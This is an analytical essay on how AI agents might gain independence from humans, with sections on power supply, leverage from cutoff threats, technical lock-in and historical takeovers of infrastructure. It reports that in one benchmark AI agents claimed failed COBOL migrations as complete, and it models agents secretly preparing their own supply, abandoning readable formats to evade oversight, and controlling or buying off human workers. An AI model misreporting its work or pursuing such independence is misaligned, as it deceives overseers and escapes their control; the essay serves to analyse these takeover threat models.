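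Companies have used both long contracts and ownership to secure electricity. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart, and in 2025 Meta signed a 20-year deal with a nuclear plant in Illinois. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power it needed. In December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion plus debt.

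A company that generates its own power still needs turbines, gas and permits. Only a few manufacturers make the largest turbines, and by 2025 buyers faced waits of several years. In Memphis, xAI needed a permit from the county health department, and local groups fought the permit over air pollution. Companies like xAI have replaced one set of human suppliers with another, and they still employ people to run the equipment they own.

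These moves could still make independence easier for AI agents later. A company that owns its power stations can automate them without persuading a supplier. If AI systems came to run such a company, chip design, data centres and electricity would already be under one management, and human firms would have paid much of the cost of integrating them.

### When does a threat to cut off supply backfire?

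People could use AI agents' dependence deliberately, by threatening to withhold electricity or chips unless the agents met certain demands. But every threat also reminds the agents what they would gain by having their own supply. Let D be the yearly value of what people demand, q the chance each year that they cut off the supply anyway, and L what the agents would lose if they did. If having their own supply would cost S to set up and no more to run than they pay now, the agents gain by leaving when

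(D + qL)/r > S,

where r is the discount rate, as in the switching rule.

If S is 1,000 and r is 10%, the agents will put up with demands and risks worth up to 100 a year. A 2% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost them 3,000 is a risk worth 60, so people can demand only 40 before the agents do better to leave. If people halve the risk, they can demand 70, so in this example they gain more by being reliable than by making the agents fear a cut-off.

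If better robots lowered S to 300, the agents would accept only 30 a year, and a 2% risk of a cut-off would make them leave even if people demanded nothing. People would have to reduce that risk to below 1% to keep the agents.

The formula assumes that the agents can build their own supply at once and without interference. In practice, building it would take years, and the agents would still need people throughout. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would notice the attempt, stop it and cut off the agents' existing supply as punishment. With S at 300, the agents would have a 50% chance of succeeding and would face an expected loss of 1,500 on top of the 300. The attempt would be worthwhile only if independence were worth more than 360 a year to them, compared with 30 if there were no such risk.

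People's leverage over AI agents is therefore stronger than the agents' motive to supply themselves while independence is slow and expensive and people are able and willing to stop the agents from preparing for it. The motive becomes stronger when robots make independence cheap, when people often or unpredictably threaten to cut off supplies, or when nobody objects to the preparations. The lack of objection may matter most, since companies are already building power stations and designing chips for ordinary commercial reasons. A threat is also most useful in a short crisis, before the agents have time to build anything. Threats repeated over many years would be more likely to push the agents to supply themselves, as embargoes have led some countries to learn to make the embargoed goods.

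An agent's incentive to supply itself also depends on what people use the threat of a cutoff for. If they cut off only agents that break known rules, an agent that intends to follow the rules has little to fear and little reason to leave, while one that intends to break them has the strongest reason to build its own supply. Predictable rules would therefore mainly reassure the agents that people have least reason to worry about.

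People also have to choose between giving AI agents reason to stay dependent on them and keeping the ability to shut the agents down. If many countries and companies competed to supply AI agents, no single supplier could exploit their dependence, and the agents would have less reason to supply themselves. But an agent that one country cut off could then buy from another, so people would find it harder to shut down a dangerous AI. If hospitals and banks ran on the same power lines and data centres as the agents, people could not cut off the agents without hurting themselves. The agents could then feel safer depending on people, but people would hesitate to cut them off even when they needed to.

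## Would AI agents keep the technical standards and software humans built?

AI agents exchange messages in formats that people agreed on decades ago, and they run on software that people wrote. An agent could build its own power station without anyone else having to change, but it could not replace the internet's addressing system alone, because a new format is useless until others adopt it. Economists call this a network effect, where something becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects and switching costs can cause lock-in, in which users keep a technology because leaving it would take more money or effort than staying, even where a better one exists.

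### How chance can choose a standard

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a simple model to show how a technology can win by luck. The model is best known from the version he published in 1989. In it, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B for good. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each customer's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 7.5, and each technology is worth 1 more for every earlier customer who chose it. A customer who prefers B will still choose A once A is three customers ahead, because 7.5 + 3 is more than 10.

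If the first seven customers prefer A, B, A, A, B, A and A, then A leads by five to two, and everyone afterwards chooses it, whatever they prefer. After another 100 customers, A has 105 users and B still has two. The next customer who prefers B would get a benefit of 112.5 from A and 12 from B, so a small subsidy for B would not change their choice. If the first seven customers had had the opposite preferences, everyone afterwards would have chosen B. On average, it takes nine customers to settle which one wins.

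The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while B is worth 8 but would gain 2 with each. The first customer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 50 customers A is worth 60, but B would have been worth 108 with the same number of users.

Not every technology works like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market. The customers in Arthur's model also ignore what later customers might do, and they can't agree among themselves to choose B.

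### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter that Remington began making in 1873, whose inventor had rearranged the letters to stop the type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rivals had keyboards that David considered more sensible. But the people who developed touch typing later that decade designed it for Remington's layout. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY too.

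David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists switched to August Dvorak's patented layout and became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, they explained what was wrong with the Navy study. The 14 typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75%, compared with 28% for the 18 who retrained on QWERTY. But the Navy's researchers measured the two groups differently, and one of the differences cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies at the time and, by one account, ran the experiment himself.

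Farrell and Klemperer note in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) that QWERTY may be only a few per cent slower than Dvorak. They still think QWERTY shows how strong network effects can be, because new typists have nothing to unlearn and nearly all of them choose it anyway. If Dvorak were 5% faster and typing took up a fifth of the working day, learning it would be worth 1% of a typist's earnings, so using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least that much.

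According to Farrell and Klemperer, lock-in is common but seldom absolute. Users may all wait for someone else to switch first, because going first is risky. Farrell and Klemperer quote a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of Intel, that an incompatible product has to be "ten times better" to succeed. But users can also switch too quickly, because they ignore the harm to those they leave behind. Switching is easier when a converter links the old standard to the new one, when people can use both, when the market is growing fast, or when one large user goes first.

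Some economists doubt that lock-in to a worse product happens often. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of it in their laboratory markets. But coordination is probably much easier in a laboratory market because it is far smaller than the internet.

AI agents would have most of the advantages on Farrell and Klemperer's list. They could learn a new format almost at once, use it alongside the old one, and translate for anyone who hadn't switched. In David's story, the typists' skills were the hardest part of the system to change. For AI agents, the hardest part would be the equipment, and skills would be the easiest.

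If a few AI lineages did most of the world's computing, they could also agree on a date to switch standards. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when connecting lines use it too. Even so, railways in the American South agreed on a date and changed the gauge of about 11,500 miles of track over two days in 1886.

### Old systems that people still use

COBOL, a programming language for business, dates from 1959. Nearly 40% of the world's banks still rely on it, according to an OpenAI figure in 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets maintaining decades-old systems, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

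Governments have the same problem. In 2023 the US tax service still kept individual taxpayers' accounts in a system from the 1960s. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, explains that the business rules and links to other databases that organisations have built around the code over decades are a bigger obstacle to replacing such systems than the language itself.

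The internet's move to a new addressing system has also been slow. The older system, IPv4, dates from 1981 and allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in 1995, and the central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Yet in 2025, slightly under half of Google's users connected over IPv6.

A device with only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. The first networks to adopt IPv6 therefore had to keep running IPv4 as well, which meant extra work for little immediate benefit. Network operators also used a technique that lets many devices share one IPv4 address, which made it easier to put off the change. Technical fixes of this kind can help users keep an old standard as well as move to a new one.

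### What AI does to the cost of leaving

AI is making old software much faster to change. In 2025 Celal Ziftci and colleagues at Google reported that three developers had used AI to complete 39 code migrations in a year. AI wrote about 69% of the edits, and the developers estimated that it had halved the time the work took. The same year, Airbnb reported that it had used AI to convert nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half of engineering time. By November 2026, according to PYMNTS, Cisco planned to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years and had given a single engineer an unlimited AI budget to do it.

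Google and Airbnb were changing code their own engineers understood and could test. Moving a whole program to another language is harder. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on this task using working programs, and in October 2026 the best model scored 69.83%. Older models did much worse on COBOL. In Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1% on COBOL, and in 97% of all failures the AI agent treated the task as successfully completed.

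OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026). But Smith calls translation only half of the challenge, because the new program must also keep the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use. For example, COBOL normally calculates in decimals, and a careless translation can introduce tiny rounding errors that add up over millions of accounts.

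In 2018, the British bank TSB successfully moved its customers' data to a new system, but the system then broke down and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

Formal verification could remove some of this risk by proving that a program has a certain property for every possible input, instead of testing it on some of them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing these proofs because a small, trusted program rejects any that are invalid, so even a model that often makes things up can be useful.

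AI is already verifying and repairing existing software on a large scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs it had found in some of them. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system.

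A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, so a program proven never to crash might still calculate pensions wrongly. For a migration, an AI could try to prove that the new program always gives the same output as the old one. Nobody would have to write down the business rules first, but the new program would also inherit the old one's mistakes.

AI can also make old systems cheaper to keep. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes a bank employee who reads a balance from a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. If an AI agent does the copying, the bank has less reason to replace the terminal.

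Suppose an old system costs a bank 10 a year more to run than a new one would. At a discount rate of 10%, replacing it is worth 100, so the bank won't pay 150 for a rewrite. If AI cut the price of the rewrite to 80 and changed nothing else, the bank would switch. But if AI also cut the extra running cost to 5 a year, replacement would be worth only 50, and the bank would keep the old system.

### How much of the delay is code?

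Changing a technical standard can take years even when the new software already exists, as the move to post-quantum cryptography shows. A large quantum computer could break the methods that have long protected most internet traffic, so the US standards agency, NIST, asked researchers to propose replacements. It published the first new standards nearly eight years later, in August 2024. A draft NIST plan would rule out the old methods after 2035.

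Websites and browsers quickly adopted the new way of agreeing on encryption keys. By October 2025 it protected more than half of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites. A few browser makers and network companies could turn it on with ordinary software updates, and a browser could fall back on the old method if a website didn't support the new one. But the new keys take up more than 1,000 bytes instead of 32, so the opening message no longer fitted into one packet, and some old network equipment dropped the connection.

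Changing how websites prove their identity is taking longer. A website does this with a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, and in late 2025 these organisations were not yet issuing post-quantum certificates to the public. Programmers had written the code for the new signatures, but browser makers and certificate issuers still had to agree on a format, and the secure devices that sign certificates needed official approval. The new signatures are also much larger, with a common type taking about 2,400 bytes instead of 64, so engineers were looking for ways to avoid slowing down every connection.

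Hardware will take longest, because some chips have the old signature checks built in permanently. Their owners can only replace the chips or wait for them to wear out.

So even if AI wrote all the code, the transition would probably take years. AI agents might shorten some of the other delays if people let them. They could accept machine-checked proofs instead of waiting months for an official laboratory, and negotiate a format in minutes. But they could not replace a chip in a satellite any faster than people can, and agents that worked for rival owners might disagree about formats for the same reasons companies do.

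### The new protocols for AI agents

Companies have already created protocols for AI agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents give each other tasks.

Both protocols use standards that people built for other purposes. Their messages are written in JSON, a text format from the early 2000s, and usually travel over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol for agents. It uses an HTTP code meaning "payment required", which the web's designers had reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used since.

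Lock-in theory would predict that new protocols will build on existing standards. A protocol that runs over HTTP can reach almost any server immediately, whereas a replacement for HTTP would begin with no users. The people who designed protocols to run over HTTP also wanted other programmers to be able to adopt them easily. AI agents might choose differently, but any replacement they designed would still start without users.

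Agents can more easily drop a standard when only the two sides of a conversation have to change. At a hackathon in February 2025, two developers demonstrated a phone call between AI agents that recognised each other as AI and switched from English to bursts of sound that carried data. The developers had programmed them to do this. The agents still used an ordinary phone connection.

Agents could also abandon existing standards inside a new data centre, because the machines there mainly need to work with each other. Amazon already uses its own network protocol between some of its servers. The data centre would still need a converter for as long as the agents found it useful to communicate with systems outside it.

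### Keeping the standards without the people

If AI agents kept human standards, they would not necessarily need humans. To use a standard, an agent needs a record of the rules and others who follow them, and those others could all be AIs. Standards can also outlast the people who set them. More than half of the world's railways use the track gauge of George Stephenson, an English engineer who died in 1848. Clocks still run clockwise, centuries after the deaths of the clockmakers who settled on that direction; Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise, a design that died out after about 1550. An economy of machines could use COBOL and IPv4 for centuries after the last human had gone, if switching always cost more than it was worth.

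Old software often contains rules that nobody ever explained in writing. A few experienced programmers may be the only people who know why those rules are there, so an organisation that relies on their knowledge needs them. An AI that can work out the rules from the code makes these programmers less necessary even if the organisation never replaces the software, so a bank could stop needing COBOL programmers within five years while still running its COBOL software for another fifty.

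Some systems involve people only because the rules require it. About four times a year, a small group meets in a secure facility in California or Virginia to sign the keys that protect the top level of the internet's naming system. In February 2020 the group had to postpone a meeting because a safe would not open. If AI agents gained control of the naming system, they could keep using it without the meetings.

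Keeping human standards would still help people oversee agents, because engineers could more easily read the agents' messages and inspect their software. But it would not give the agents a stake in people's survival. Agents that wanted to avoid oversight would have a reason to abandon readable formats first, while continuing to use the human-built networks that carried their messages.

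## Does control of infrastructure remove the need for the people who run it?

AI agents could keep using the internet's formats after everyone who designed them was gone. But a power station or chip factory needs people's work every day, so taking control of one might achieve little if the staff left. Governments and armies have several times taken over working systems and lost many of the people who ran them, and the results varied widely.

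### The Suez Canal without its pilots

In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which belonged mostly to British and French shareholders. Every large ship needed a pilot to guide it through the canal, and most of the pilots were foreigners. In September, 93 of them walked out. Time's *Nasser Reacts* reported that Egypt had 65 pilots left, only 33 of whom had experience on the canal.

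Ships kept moving after the walkout, and on the first day the remaining pilots took 42 through in two convoys. Time's *Under New Management* counted 301 ships in the first week, and its figures imply an average of about 304 a week between the nationalisation and the walkout. The job was easier because some British and French ships had gone round Africa instead. The pilots were also working extremely hard, and one was on his third full trip in five days. Only seven of those available had met the old company's standard for big ships.

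Egypt planned to put 60 more Egyptians to work as pilots after a month's training, and dozens of volunteers arrived from abroad, including from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Germany. The loss of the earlier pilots never closed the canal, although war did for several months that winter. In Hansard (1958), the record of debates in the British Parliament, an MP recalls the claim that nobody could run the canal without British pilots, and asks why more ships are using it than before they left.

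### The Abadan refinery without its managers

Five years earlier, Iran had nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, whose refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. The British staff refused to work for the new state company. The last 322 technicians left on a British cruiser in October 1951, according to Time's *Darkness in Abadan*. *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me* (Jefroudi, 2017) gives figures for the oil industry's regular workforce before and after.

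| | 1949 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign salaried staff | 3,095 | 0 |
| Foreign wage workers | 1,163 | 0 |
| Iranian salaried staff | 4,343 | 6,764 |
| Iranian wage workers | 47,369 | 48,748 |

The 1953 figures include some sites that the 1949 figures may leave out, so comparing them probably overstates the rise in Iranian staff. But Iranians clearly moved up into the empty posts, although the British had given them little chance to practise. Before nationalisation, Iranians held only 18 of the 210 jobs in Abadan's top grade.

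Production collapsed anyway, because Iran could not sell its oil. The company's tankers left, Britain organised a boycott, and the refinery's storage tanks filled up. Torkild Rieber, an American oil executive who visited for the World Bank, said Abadan could have refined seven times as much as it did if there had been buyers.

In February 1954 experts from the big Western oil companies spent six days inspecting Iran's oil fields. They found most of the equipment in unexpectedly good condition, although supervisors and spare parts were in short supply. The experts had no obvious reason to flatter the Iranians, because their employers were about to take over the industry's management after a coup organised by the CIA and MI6. Rieber estimated that the new managers would need 425 to 500 foreign technicians, about a tenth of the number of foreigners who had worked there before.

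Iranian oil workers had much more power to stop production than the British managers did. In April 1951, while the British were still in charge, a strike brought the refinery close to a shutdown for the first time since 1918, according to SOAS's *The 1951 Oil Strike in Iran* (2023). The company offered a 35% pay rise to workers who stayed at their posts.

### A coup that lasted five days

In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany. The elected ministers fled and called a general strike. According to German History in Documents and Images, traffic in Berlin stopped, the electricity, gas and water failed, and the central bank refused to pay the rebels. Kapp gave up on the fifth day.

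Officials also refused to work for Kapp. One of them, Arnold Brecht, recalled in a memoir excerpted as *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) that on the first morning he carried the chancellery's official stamps out in his coat so that Kapp's decrees would look less authoritative. His brother, who remembered earlier strikes, filled the bathtub in case the water was cut off.

Brecht thought the coup failed because the rebels had planned it badly, and he gave equal weight to the workers' resistance and the loyalty of senior officials. He said the officials found it easy to refuse because Kapp had rebelled against the lawful president, whereas in the 1930s the president himself appointed Hitler, and most senior officials went along with it. People might likewise refuse to work for an AI that seized power openly, but they would be less likely to refuse one that came to run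 their company lawfully and kept paying them.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

In March 2022, Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Its Ukrainian staff kept it running at first. Three of its six reactors were operating in early August, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*, before shelling and damaged power lines cut its output. Operators shut down the last running reactor in September, and the plant has generated no electricity since.

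The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had about 11,500 employees before the war, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. By 2024 it had about 5,000, some of them from Russia, and IAEA inspectors heard that it had 800 vacancies. The loss of senior operators was proportionally worse. Of the 159 people licensed to operate the reactors, 122 left and another 15 refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, leaving 22, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*. The operator figures come from Energoatom, the plant's legal owner, which says the job takes about ten years of training.

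The new managers have stretched their existing staff. IAEA's *Update 211* (2024) reports that they were extending operators' permits, which had covered only some of the reactors, to all six. The training centre had 119 of its original 260 instructors.

Energoatom calls this a severe shortage, but Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown". Both may be right, because generating electricity takes more skilled people than keeping cold reactors safe. Rosatom's head says the company aims to get all the units ready to generate electricity again. When the Russian regulator licensed a second unit, Rosatom said the licence confirmed that the staff's qualifications fully met Russian standards,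 according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*.

Nobody can test that claim yet because the plant has other problems. It has lost the reservoir that supplied its cooling water, and it stands on the front line. On 25 November 2026 it lost its last outside power line and had to use diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Even a shut reactor needs power to keep its fuel cool, so whoever holds the plant still needs some skilled people there.

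### What made the staff replaceable?

There were not many canal pilots, so a few dozen recruits could fill in for them. The Berlin strikers worked in so many trades that Kapp could not have replaced them all within days, however many soldiers he had. Skill also mattered, because an experienced sailor could start work on the canal after a month's training, but a reactor operator needs years.

Most of the successful replacements already knew much of the job. Iranian technicians had spent years working under British supervisors. Russia has its own nuclear industry and designed the type of reactor used at Zaporizhzhia. When a new controller has replacements like these, the old staff's experience protects them less than they might expect. AI agents are acquiring similar replacements, because software that diagnoses faults for technicians, as Google's does, learns part of the technicians' work.

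Outside recruits can help only if they are free to come. Britain pressured Germany, Sweden, Austria and Switzerland to stop technicians from going to work in Iran, as Jefroudi recounts. An AI agent might face similar bans, though it could get advice from other AI systems without anyone crossing a border.

A factory can also depend on people who work elsewhere. In 2022 Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion of Taiwan would make its factories inoperable. According to NBC Bay Area, his reason was that the factories need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

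Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, and nobody has tested his claim. But it fits what happened at Abadan, where spare parts ran short even though the equipment was much simpler and mostly idle. It fits AI agents less well, because they might be able to provide the software and diagnosis themselves and need only the chemicals, materials and parts from others. For the claim to hold, foreign suppliers would also have to refuse to sell to them. Even the boycott of Iran was incomplete. In April 1953 a Japanese tanker loaded 18,000 tons of refined oil at Abadan.

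### Does being needed help the workers?

Suppose AI agents need certain workers and can't replace them. That need could make the workers rich, but it could also give the agents a reason to stop them from leaving.

The economist Evsey Domar described this problem in a 1970 article on the causes of slavery and serfdom. Suppose there is plenty of empty land, where a peasant farming alone can grow 100 sacks of grain a year. A landowner has to pay about 100 sacks to hire that peasant, which leaves the landowner nothing. But if the government forbids peasants to leave, and each needs only 60 sacks to live on, the landowner can keep 40. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. In Russia, which had a lot of land and few people, the state tied peasants to their landlords in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

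A scarcity of labour doesn't always lead to serfdom, as Domar acknowledged. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in much of Europe in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce in England, yet wages rose and serfdom faded.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's 2011 model can produce either outcome. In it, an employer pays a worker only when the work succeeds, and can use force to make the worker accept worse terms. Suppose force costs the employer 10 and cuts the payment for success by 15. Force is worth using if the worker succeeds 90% of the time, because it saves 13.5 on average, but not if the worker succeeds half the time, when it saves only 7.5. Force therefore benefits the employer most when the employer wants a lot of effort. Workers with good alternatives are more expensive to motivate, so their employer settles for less effort and gains less from force.

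When workers become scarce, what they produce becomes more valuable, which makes coercion more attractive to employers. Workers' alternatives also improve as other employers bid for them, which makes coercion less attractive. In the model, coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found evidence of the first effect in nineteenth-century Britain, where workers could go to prison for leaving a job before their contract ended. When demand for an industry's products rose, employers prosecuted more of their workers.

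At Zaporizhzhia, a shortage of skilled operators coincided with violence against staff. Energoatom says Russia has detained and tortured employees who refused contracts with Rosatom. The Kyiv Independent reports that the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds has counted at least 78 power plant workers treated this way, and a UN official told the newspaper that one employee was beaten to death in a police station. Many of those who escaped had somewhere better to go, which counts as an alternative in the model. War and occupation explain much of this violence, so it doesn't show that scarcity alone would have caused it.

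The danger for people who worked for AI agents would be that their skills stayed valuable while their other options got worse. A technician wanted by several AI companies could demand high pay. But if one AI lineage controlled all the data centres and had automated most other jobs, the technician might have nowhere else to go. Savings, a public income and laws against forced labour would then matter more than the technician's skill. Competition between AI lineages discourages each of them from looking after workers they all share, but it would at least give those workers a choice of employer.

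Acemoglu and Wolitzky also found that coercion works less well in jobs where workers must first learn skills useful only to their employer. Few people would spend ten years learning such a job if the employer could then take away the benefit. An AI that relied on human expertise would have some reason to treat its experts well, but it would have less reason if it could supply the expertise itself.

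### Workers with cameras and earpieces

In their Asterisk debate, Ajeya Cotra asks Timothy B. Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population running. They wear cameras on their heads and get instructions from the AIs through earpieces. The AIs would no longer need chip industry specialists, because they would have all the knowledge themselves and need people only for manual work.

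Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable price, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests it would take thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee suggests tens of millions of people. Lee argues that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could use unreliable robots instead and keep repairing them. But he ends up unsure whether the number is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

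Earpieces would make workers much easier to replace. Someone who only follows instructions doesn't need ten years of training, so the AI could choose from billions of people instead of a few thousand. Cameras would also make it easier to check that workers did what they were told. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, both changes would make coercion more practical, although an AI with so many applicants might not need to coerce anyone.

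AI agents have begun to hire people, on a tiny scale and under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes businesses that Andon Labs, a start-up, has handed over to AI agents. When a café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

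Luna later recommended dismissing an employee. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna had spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision before carrying it out. One of the company's founders thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. This is mildly reassuring about Luna, but the workers' protection came from a human company and the law.

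RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people for errands, provides weaker evidence. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer. But humans write some of the advertisements too, as heise online's *Rent a human* points out, and an Ars Technica reporter earned nothing on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The German newspaper *Die Zeit* found no completed jobs, according to a blog post by Artificial Studio (2026). The company says on its Y Combinator page that people now collect data for AI and robotics companies through the site, and that it is running experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor guide to how much work AI agents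 pay people to do.

### Why a small workforce would weaken everyone else

People can withhold their work from an AI only if enough of them refuse. If an AI needs n workers and N people could do the job, a boycott stops the work only when the share who refuse is greater than

1 - n/N.

Suppose 100,000 people can maintain one kind of power station. If the AI needs 50,000 of them, a boycott works once more than half refuse. If robots cut the number needed to 1,000, more than 99% have to refuse. If earpieces then let any of a billion adults do the job, the AI needs only one willing person in a million. Robots lower the number of people needed (n) and earpieces raise the number who can do the job (N), so both make a boycott harder.

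A small workforce is also cheaper to win over. Paying 10,000 people $1 million each per year would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what TSMC spent on factories and equipment in 2025. Paying 20 million people the same amount would cost $20 trillion. So the few people an AI still needed might be very well paid and have little reason to risk their position for anyone else.

Something similar happened on a small scale at Abadan, where the state company kept its regular employees on the payroll throughout the boycott, even when it had so little work for them that it sent some to mend the city's roads. Iranians in senior posts gained most, and some moved into the houses the British had left. But Jefroudi reports that about 15,000 contract workers lost their jobs, and the cooks, gardeners and servants who had worked for the British lost their employers.

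Essential workers can still use their position on behalf of others, as the people who cut off Berlin's electricity and water did in 1920. Their unions kept the strike going for several days after Kapp left, to press their own political demands. A few thousand technicians would find it easier to organise than tens of millions of workers scattered around the world. But an AI could also get to know each technician and make each one a separate offer.

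## How fast, and at what cost, have countries ended a dependence?

AI agents that took over a power station and kept its staff would still need fuel, spare parts and chips from people elsewhere. Countries have often tried to escape this kind of dependence on foreign suppliers. They can find another supplier, use less of the product or make it themselves, but only the last makes them self-sufficient.

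### Rubber for a world war

In early 1942 Japan captured most of the rubber plantations in Southeast Asia, and the United States lost 97% of its rubber supply. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) reports that the US stockpile peaked that April at about 634,000 tons, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. The quickest remedy was to use less, and consumption fell by half in 1942. The government rationed petrol and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, mainly to save tyres.

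The government also paid for 51 plants to make synthetic rubber. Output of the main type rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 756,042 tons in 1945, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. American Affairs ranks the programme among the most successful industrial policies in American history.

Field is less impressed. The hardest part was making the main ingredient, butadiene, a gas that nobody produced commercially. The original plan was to make it all from petroleum by an untested process, which suited the oil companies. Planners later added simpler plants that made it from alcohol, and by June 1944 these had produced about three-quarters of all the butadiene.

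Synthetic rubber never fully replaced natural rubber. Almost every product needed a blend of the two, and aeroplane tyres needed natural rubber alone. Officials expected to run out of natural rubber in 1946 if the war went on.

The plants cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run, or about $2.2 billion in total over two years. Field calculates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. On those figures, the stockpile was worth buying if the chance of a cut-off was above 36%, even if nobody could have resold the rubber in peacetime. Many people thought war with Japan was likely, but Jesse Jones, the official in charge of the money, held out for lower prices.

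Money could not speed up every alternative. In 1930, army major Dwight Eisenhower recommended growing guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Congress agreed to pay for it in March 1942, but guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers eventually ploughed most of it under.

### Petrol from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but little oil. Stranges traces its synthetic fuel industry to Friedrich Bergius, who began working in 1910 on turning coal into oil, and to a second process that Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented in 1923. The fuel was too expensive to compete with imports. In December 1933 the new Nazi government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a minimum price for the fuel, according to German History in Documents and Images.

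Germany still imported about 70% of its oil in 1938. From 1940 to 1944, synthetic fuel met about half of its needs. Production peaked in early 1944 at more than 124,000 barrels a day from 25 plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Early Days of Coal Research*. Making its own fuel protected Germany against a blockade, but it concentrated production in a small number of plants, which Allied bombers began attacking in May 1944. By February 1945, output of synthetic aviation petrol had fallen to 0.5% of its early-1944 level.

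### Russian gas and a Russian-run grid

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied 45% of the European Union's gas imports. By the first half of 2025 its share was 13%, according to BalticWind.EU. European countries achieved this mostly by buying more gas from Norway and the United States, and partly by using less.

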